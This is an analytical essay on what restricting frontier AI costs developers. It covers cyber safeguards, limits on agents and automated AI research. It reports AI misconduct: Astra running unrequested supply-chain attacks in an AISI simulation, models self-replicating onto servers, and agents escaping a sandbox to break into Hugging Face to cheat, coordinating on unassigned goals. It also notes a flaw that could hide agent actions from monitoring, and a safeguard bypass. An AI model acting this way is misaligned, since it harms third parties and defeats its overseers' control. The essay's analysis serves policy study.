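In June Anthropic tried to recover those sales by releasing one model as two products. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Fable's classifiers, which work like the ones that screen for biological weapons, sorted security requests into four categories.

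| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
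| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Much of the high-risk category is everyday work for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report what they find. Anthropic blocked the category anyway because a classifier with access only to the request can't determine whether the system's owner has agreed to the attack.

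Anthropic aimed to block Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, and to let it find the rest. Its example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found it just before then would have been dangerous, but the same ability would not help an attacker today, because every security scanner detects it. The restriction applies to Fable's lead over its competitors more than to the skill itself. That makes sense for safety but is commercially awkward, because customers pay extra for a model that finds what others miss.

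When the classifiers blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. According to Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, a figure that includes requests about biology and attempts to copy the model. Most customers kept Fable for most of their work and got an answer from Opus for the rest. Security workers fared worse, because the safeguards could block legitimate research or pass it to the weaker model, according to OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and admits that this policy had "real costs" with customers.

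### Nearly three weeks off the market

Three days after the launch, the American government banned Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past the safeguards and used it to make Fable identify several vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

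If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over an ability that ordinary competing products also had. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, but it is right to compare its model with others, because evidence that someone bypassed a safeguard doesn't by itself show that they gained a dangerous ability.

Anthropic brought Fable back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is probably the clearest evidence in the episode that hacking is hard to separate from programming, since tighter limits on finding vulnerabilities also made the product worse for people who were just fixing programs.

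The suspension did no obvious lasting damage to sales. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was 47 percent higher than in the previous three months. Revenue might have grown faster without the suspension and the extra false alarms, but the increase makes a large loss of customers unlikely.

### Selling a model rated Critical

A model reaches "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met the threshold, and began selling it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

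The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra broke through the protections of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws, but that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded in Irregular's tests. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have tried harder. A law that limited sales at the Critical level would have to settle such differences first.

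OpenAI withheld Astra's advanced security abilities from the public and gave them to a small group of testers, including the American government and companies that protect critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Other defenders would get access later through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security users. OpenAI also trained the public version to refuse more requests. In tests where attackers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers were meant to catch requests the model failed to refuse.

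OpenAI still sold Astra as its best general model despite the restrictions. The company claimed improvements in software engineering, science and using a computer, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. But some of the most impressive scores came from a version that ordinary customers can't use. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI notes beside results from a newer version of that test that they reflect the access vetted defenders get, not the ordinary product.

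The loudest complaints at launch were about the wait for Astra, which paying subscribers had expected to get immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within hours for a "messy rollout". OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no direct connection to security. A person using ChatGPT could review the flagged action and continue, but an API customer's task would stop, so a company that left an agent working overnight could lose the night to one false alarm.

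### The ability is still there

Astra's refusals don't mean that it can't attack. In September AISI published results from a simulation it ran before Astra's release, with the cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a software supply chain attack, which means it tampered with code that other programs depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks were unrequested and outside the scope of the task.

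The percentages measure inclination as well as ability, since a model that could attack but stuck to its instructions would score zero. The increase from 6.3 to 29.2 percent therefore doesn't measure how much more skilled Astra is. AISI also cautions that the models may have behaved differently because they detected the simulation. But Astra could not have completed the attacks if OpenAI had removed its hacking skill, and OpenAI's usual safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

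In December, AISI reported a harder test that measured skill more directly. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and told the models to gain control of part of it. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026.

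The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on digital security, warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended company. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has tighter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair answer about the risk from ordinary customers, but the safeguards don't help if somebody steals the weights, so OpenAI also encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts which of its own staff can use them.

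### Defenders on the wrong side of the limit

The strongest objection to these restrictions is that they may help attackers. A criminal can use a stolen account, or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, while an honest security team has to accept the refusal. The Vanguard USA reported that some researchers made this complaint about Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defenders. Since open-weight models are only months behind on hacking tasks, a defender who waits a year for approval may be worse off than with no restrictions at all.

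Supporters of wide access also argue that defenders gain more than attackers from finding the same flaw. Once the owner of a program repairs a flaw, nobody can use it against the updated version. The owner can also search the program before release, when no attacker has a copy. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It says it does not block all such work in Fable because the security community has long held that finding flaws and responsibly disclosing them does more good than harm.

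OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to prepare fixes for 948 potential problems in the core of the Linux operating system at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. If that price is typical, companies could afford to check a lot of software that nobody examines closely today.

Finding a flaw protects people only after someone installs the repair. Publishing the repair can even help attackers, who can study it to work out what was wrong. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if they can't update or monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A large software company may manage that, but a hospital whose scanner runs on a ten-year-old computer probably can't. Giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws could easily leave that hospital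 less safe.

The argument that defenders gain more than attackers is therefore a good one for actively maintained software, but much weaker for other software. It supports giving maintainers access first and the public access later, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It is also a reason for AI developers to approve defenders quickly, because defenders can't use their head start until they have access.

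OpenAI has tried to widen access without releasing the models to everyone. By August, Daybreak had two tiers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Blue offered general models adapted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offered models specially trained for tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI also gave access to security and consulting companies, including CrowdStrike and IBM, which use the models on their customers' behalf. The partner agrees with each customer which systems to test, and OpenAI may require identity checks, records of the work and human oversight. A small firm can therefore benefit from the models without applying for access itself, but it has to pay a partner. Volunteers who maintain free software often can't afford to.

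### What it costs to restrict access

Fable's figures allow a rough estimate of the commercial loss. If the 5 percent of sessions that triggered its safeguards brought in 5 percent of revenue, and the weaker model's answers were worth half as much, the loss would be 2.5 percent. Programmers tend to spend more and presumably trigger the cyber classifiers more often, so the affected share of revenue could be twice as high, making the loss about 5 percent. The new classifier that followed the suspension would increase the loss somewhat.

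Removing the ability would cost far more. Agents, mostly for programming, bring in an estimated 40 to 75 percent of Anthropic's revenue. If a model that knew too little to hack were even a quarter less useful for that work, Anthropic would lose 10 to 19 percent of its revenue. The loss could be much larger, since nobody has shown how to make a leading programming model that can't find serious flaws in a program.

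Developers can also sell the restricted ability to approved customers. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so sales may cover the cost of vetting in cybersecurity, though they probably wouldn't in virology. The chance to sell access gives both companies an incentive to present their restricted models as exceptionally powerful, so AISI's tests deserve more weight than the developers' own.

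Restricting access is the realistic way to limit AI hacking, at least until someone finds a way to remove hacking ability without losing programming ability. It would preserve most of the commercial value, but it protects people only while the developer controls every copy of the model and rivals don't sell the same ability without checks. Mythos Preview had a rival with similar test scores within weeks, so defenders' head start may be very short.

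## Can agents be kept within limits and still do paid work?

Vetting customers helps keep out dishonest ones, but it doesn't stop an agent from causing harm while working for an honest one. Preventing that requires limiting what the agent itself can do. Critics expect such limits to do the most commercial damage, since many customers buy agents because they work unsupervised. The damage depends on which part of the agent's autonomy a limit restricts.

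Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to handle invoices from its suppliers. The agent might have a long task, such as working through 600 invoices overnight. It might have wide permissions, such as access to the company's email, accounts and bank. It might also choose its own goals, for example by deciding that the company needs better suppliers and starting to negotiate with some.

The wholesaler is certainly paying for an agent that can do the long task, because otherwise a clerk would have to do it. It gives the agent wide permissions so that it can settle invoices, but an agent that could pay only known suppliers would be worth nearly as much. The wholesaler has little reason to pay for an agent that chooses its own goals. A customer who tells an agent to "increase profits" comes closest to wanting that, but even this customer wants it to choose only the means and would be alarmed if it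 pursued a different goal.

### An ability with almost no market

Autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep running, is the easiest part of autonomy to give up. Customers who rent Claude or GPT never receive the weights, so they have no use for an agent that can copy them. A company that runs an open-weight model may want software that starts more copies when demand rises, but it also wants to know how many are running and be able to switch them off, so a rule against copies that no accountable person controls would cost it almost nothing.

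The skills needed for self-replication are much more valuable than self-replication itself. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for this ability, divides it into obtaining the model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing a copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running beyond human control. The tasks include opening an account with a cloud provider and sending a payment. Companies pay engineers to rent servers, manage passwords and install software, and they increasingly want agents to do the same work. Agents without those skills would be much less useful to them.

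Models have improved quickly at these tasks. AISI reported that on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. But AISI tested the steps separately and in simplified form, often with simulated versions of outside services. A system with an independent 60 percent chance at each of four steps would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. The models were weakest at the later steps, installing copies and keeping access to the machines, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

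Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has since tested the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that three open-weight models each broke into a vulnerable server and installed a working copy of themselves. The copy then did the same to another server. But the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network would attract attention.

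The objection about file size is weaker for small models. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading by themselves across devices such as smart TVs and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The company said such a system "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*). Anthropic competes with the makers of free models, so it benefits if people worry about them. But if the warning is right, limits on Claude won't prevent this kind of replication, however little they cost Anthropic.

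### What people let agents do

The software that connects agents to the outside world gives some idea of which permissions people want. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 agent tools that developers had published for the most common open standard by February 2026. A "tool" here is a single function an agent can use, such as searching for tickets or sending an email. The word has a different meaning in the older argument about tools and agents.

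About 51 percent of the tools only read information, 13 percent help the agent analyse it, and 36 percent act on the world, for example by editing a file. But the share of downloads going to tools that act rose from 27 to 65 percent in 16 months, and from 21 to 71 percent among tools published by registered companies. A rule that let agents read but not act would therefore block much of what people now install these tools to do.

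Downloads are only a rough guide to paid work. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers, the packages in which developers publish tools. The figures count installations, not uses, and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. About 90 percent of server downloads were for software work, so the study is also weak evidence of what an accountant or a nurse would want.

The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to restrict than single-purpose tools. A company can easily block a tool that only sends cryptocurrency, or require approval for its use, because the risk is obvious. An agent with a browser can order office supplies or empty a bank account, depending on which sites it can log in to. Customers may want such broad access mostly because one browser saves them from setting up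 a separate connection to every program.

Agents are also getting more ways to spend money. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. But the total number of tools rose about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools don't seem to have spread faster than other tools.

Much of the work already fits within limits. In risky occupations, most published tools do the safer parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Stein also cites a survey in which 68 percent of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some may have done so only because agents then made too many mistakes. If so, they will want longer runs as agents improve.

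### Permissions, sandboxes and spending caps

A company can start by giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) found that OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents, gave an agent access to 15 tools when it was summarising a document and used only one. Their system reduced the 15 to four. On a standard test of 97 harmless tasks, agents restricted by the system succeeded at 89.7 percent, one task fewer than unrestricted agents, which succeeded at 90.7 percent.

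Those restrictions would probably hinder programmers much more than their apparently small effect on useful work suggests. In a separate run, the system blocked every attempt to run a command, as well as about 22 harmless attempts to write files. A programming agent needs to run commands to test its work, unlike an agent that summarises documents.

The restrictions also did little to stop hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 88.9 percent of the time with the restrictions and 90.3 percent without them. If an agent's job is to send emails, a hidden instruction can make it send the wrong one, and taking away its other permissions won't prevent that.

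A sandbox, or isolated environment, limits the damage a misbehaving agent can do. The agent works on copies of files inside a virtual computer, and a person or another program checks the result before anyone uses it. This suits programming, because the agent can write and test a change without affecting the version customers use. It doesn't suit tasks like booking a hotel, where the agent has to act outside the sandbox.

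Caps on time and spending are simpler. The wholesaler might stop its agent after three hours or $50 of computing, and limit each payment to $2,000. It would lose only the work that exceeded those limits, and a person could still take over. But a time limit wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the accounts in its first minute, so the company would still need to restrict permissions.

### A legal ceiling on agency

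All of these limits apply to an agent's surroundings. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and limiting agency inside the model. It divides agency into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking), and goal persistence (how much it keeps trying after setbacks).

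They suggest training probes that estimate each property from the model's internal activity. An operator could then turn a property up or down with an "agency slider", which changes that activity as follows:

new activity = old activity + α × v

Here v is the direction in the model's activity that the probe associates with a trait such as persistence, and α sets how strongly and which way the slider pushes. Regulators could use the measurements to require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban agents above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

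Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach still needs empirical validation. A legal ceiling would work only if a given reading meant the same thing in OpenAI's models as in Anthropic's. Developers would also have an incentive to train models that scored low without behaving any differently. The ceiling could also cost developers revenue, because programmers pay for a persistent agent, one that sees a test fail, works out why and tries again. An agent that gives up easily might be less likely to look for a way out of its sandbox, but it would also leave more bugs unfixed.

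### Ten approvals in four hours

The most familiar limit is to make the agent ask a person for approval before it takes a risky step. Suppose a task takes a person 240 minutes, and an agent can do it with ten approvals that take three minutes each. The approvals take 30 minutes in total, so 87.5 percent of the labour saving from an agent that needs no approvals remains.

Cutting a four-hour task to 30 minutes of a supervisor's time is an excellent result for a company with one such task a day. But a company with plenty of work will run into a limit, because a supervisor can approve at most eight of these tasks in four hours, however fast the agents are.

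The table shows how many tasks eight agents can finish in four hours if each agent stops while it waits for approval and the supervisor wastes no time.

| Agent's own working time per task | With one supervisor | Without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 210 minutes | 8 | 9 |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 32 |
| 6 minutes | 8 | 320 |

The company loses about one task in nine to approvals with the slowest agents and 312 out of 320 with the fastest, although the labour saving on each task is still 87.5 percent. An approval rule that seems to block little work when it is introduced can therefore block most of it once agents get faster.

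A company could hire more supervisors, but then it would be paying wages for every extra task. It could also require fewer approvals. If only two of the ten steps are dangerous, the supervisor spends six minutes on each task and can handle 40 in four hours, five times as many as when approving all ten steps. But someone has to know in advance which two steps are dangerous.

Even the original eight tasks would require 80 decisions about different pieces of work in four hours, with no breaks. A tired supervisor may start approving things without reading them. The company would then be paying for supervision that adds very little safety.

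### Agents that kept trying

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to make a model persistent enough to be useful without making it dangerous. In July OpenAI described a new model that could keep trying to reach an objective over a long period. When earlier models ran into the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and went back to the user. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

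That month, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their tasks by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI had cut them off from the internet, but they got out through a shared internal service that they needed for some of their work. This is a common weakness of sandboxes, because any connection that makes an agent more useful could also let it escape.

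The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began helping the group, though nobody had given them permission to choose new goals. A long task, a persistent model and a gap in the isolation were enough for this to happen. A rule that only forbids customers from buying agents with open-ended goals might therefore not prevent other agents from acting as if they had such goals.

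Human oversight failed too. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July didn't realise how serious it was. OpenAI began a full investigation only after a security alert on July 19.

Capping the agents' effort might have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents most involved had also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. OpenAI would have lost very little by stopping them earlier, since they were making no progress on most of those tasks.

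The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's commercial products and were taking a test that asked them to hack, so the incident is weak evidence that an ordinary customer's agent will attack somebody. But it wasn't isolated. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, a configuration error let another research model reach the internet.

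METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### The cost of switching tools off

OpenAI responded to the September escape with a much blunter limit. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other work in which they used tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which gave them internet access. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked.

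OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the cost of the September pause, but it has described the effects of its response to the Hugging Face incident. It stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code. It reviewed the remaining work case by case and paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements, and many projects involving its Astra model were still on hold in mid-August. In September, OpenAI added that the training pause had not stopped all of its research.

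The direct costs were probably small compared with the delays. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the July attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of the $3.7 billion OpenAI took in during 2024.

Monitoring is a more lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored work. If computing makes up half the price of an agent's work, that would raise the price by 10 percent.

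The September pause applied to OpenAI's own research, so we can't tell from it what customers would have lost. A similar ban on commercial products would remove agents altogether. Agents bring in an estimated 40 to 75 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and the company would lose whatever part of that customers didn't spend on chatbots instead. Monitoring would let customers keep their agents at a somewhat higher price, as long as it caught dangerous actions in time to stop them. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, which may be too slow for an agent that can finish a task in six minutes.

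## Can automated AI research be restricted when developers prize it most?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 interrupted the use of AI to build better AI, which is probably the use developers value most. Researchers at AI companies now have agents write training code, run experiments and analyse the results. Restricting this work could decide who has the best model next year, so developers have much more reason to resist such a restriction than a limit on weapons knowledge.

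### Less time to deal with everything else

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the ability to do AI research, including engineering and chip design, the most worrying capability. Once AI can do all of this, he expects progress to become extremely fast. Developers might quickly go from easily controlled systems to superintelligence that might be very difficult to control. Governments would have little time to respond to whatever else the new systems made possible, and a company or country with a small lead could turn it into a decisive advantage.

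Automated AI research makes other risks worse by leaving less time to deal with them. A hospital that needs two years to secure its computers will be ready if a dangerous hacking model is three years away, but not if automated research brings it forward to next year. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict a much larger speedup, with many years of progress compressed into months.

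Even a modest speed-up causes problems for the people who check the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the result of 11 weeks' work inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. If so, the models improved during those 11 weeks by about as much as they would once have improved in 22. Anthropic also finished training two unreleased models between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

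### A lead that grows

Suppose two companies improve their models at the same rate, and one is six months ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough at research to double the company's pace, and the rival's AI reaches the same point six months later. In those six months, the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old rate. The gap between the companies' models has therefore doubled, even though the rival is still six months behind.

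According to thezvi, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He wants the race to stop, so Anthropic may have put this more cautiously than he does. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reported.

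In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that believed both statements would want everyone to slow down together, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for that on September 12. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, did not. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, but won't slow down alone.

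### How much faster is the research going?

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure, so it is weak evidence of how much work the company could get done without its researchers.

METR measured how fast the models themselves were improving, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers that number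 very uncertain.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval implies. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 using other methods, and only 1.4 when it included all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One possible explanation is that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Another is that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

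But METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers in informal polls, where those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Both results can still be true. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45 percent unchanged, the whole process would go about twice as fast. Some of that 45 percent would presumably be time spent waiting for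 experiments to finish.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that tests like these favour problems with answers that a computer can check. Developers also train models on such problems. A program marks each answer, and training makes the successful kind of response more likely. This could quickly make a model better at code and mathematics without making it any better at deciding what to investigate. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents received the research questions of unpublished papers, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept following approaches that had clearly failed.

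This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do research alone, but a weaker objection to METR's finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assistance, so the researchers can still choose what to investigate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts many of METR's conclusions. He says METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

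### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's own public estimates were lower. In August it said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of that document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR thinks the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

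The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters because Anthropic has promised to watch for a dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a poor staff survey.

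A law that set a limit at twice the old pace would have the same problem, because the measured pace depends so much on the method. Outsiders can't settle the matter either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the removal by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, but the public is left relying on METR's judgement.

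### Would the loop keep going?

Doubling the pace of AI research doesn't necessarily lead to another doubling. Suppose a company runs AI researchers on a fixed number of chips. Each time they make the software twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many of them, but the next doubling is harder because they have already found the easier ideas. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, twice as many researchers will finish it in three quarters of the time. After a first doubling in 12 months, the second would take nine months and the third less than seven. If each doubling took three times as much research, progress would slow down, with the second taking 18 months and the third 27.

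In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who also co-wrote the Mechanize essay, put the odds that this loop runs away at about even if research effort is all that matters. But researchers also need computers to run experiments, so Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of computing to stop the acceleration. They cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and say that if the same value held between research effort and computing, the loop would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

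A rough calculation shows how much a fixed supply of computing could limit the speedup from automated research. If researchers and experimental computing had equal weight in producing results, and the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.7, an unlimited supply of AI researchers on the same computers would make research about five times as fast. That falls short of explosive growth, but it would still fit five years of progress into one, leaving too little time for anyone who needs two years to prepare.

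Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. METR saw no evidence that a lack of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent progress in the next 12 months, although it isn't confident and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times. In a July 2026 post for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new economic model of whether the feedback could sustain itself.

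### A small part of the economy

Erdil and Barnett's essay is mostly about where AI's economic value will come from, and they expect far more of it to come from ordinary work than from research. They estimate that research and development added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Half of that came from research paid for by private companies, and they attribute the other half to public funding and the wider benefits of research. Output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year, so research explains roughly a fifth of the growth. New equipment explains around half, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. Americans also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

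One objection is that official statistics undercount the benefits of research, since ideas spread to people who never paid for them. Erdil and Barnett answer that even if research caused all productivity growth not explained by more equipment or labour, a 1 percent increase in research spending would raise output only about half as much as a 1 percent increase in labour. A stronger objection is that economic output poorly measures what a cure for cancer is worth to patients.

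A ban on automating AI research would cost more than these figures suggest. The cost looks very low because AI research is only a small part of all research. But AI research also produces the systems that would do ordinary work, so delaying it would delay the larger value of that work too. We can't estimate this added cost from the productivity record since 1988, because earlier research never produced a machine that could do most jobs.

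Erdil and Barnett also argue that replacing a researcher takes much more than reasoning. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six. The others require skills such as handling samples, using laboratory equipment or directing a long study. They say that by the time AI can do all of that, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

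Critics reply that AI research is unusually easy to automate because it happens mostly on computers, failed attempts do little harm, and few regulations require a human to do it. AI researchers also earn enough to make even expensive agents worth paying for. Events since 2025 support the critics on timing. AI may have nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic by October 2026. That July, the best agent tested on freelance projects completed only about a sixth of them acceptably. But Erdil and Barnett were writing about full automation of research, which hasn't happened, so they may still be right that it will come after most other jobs are automated.

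If the abilities are as closely connected as they think, removing a model's ability to do AI research would also make it worse at a great deal of ordinary work. Leaving the ability in place and forbidding its use for AI research would lose much less commercial value, provided research is as small a part of the economy as they think.

### MacAskill's narrow ban

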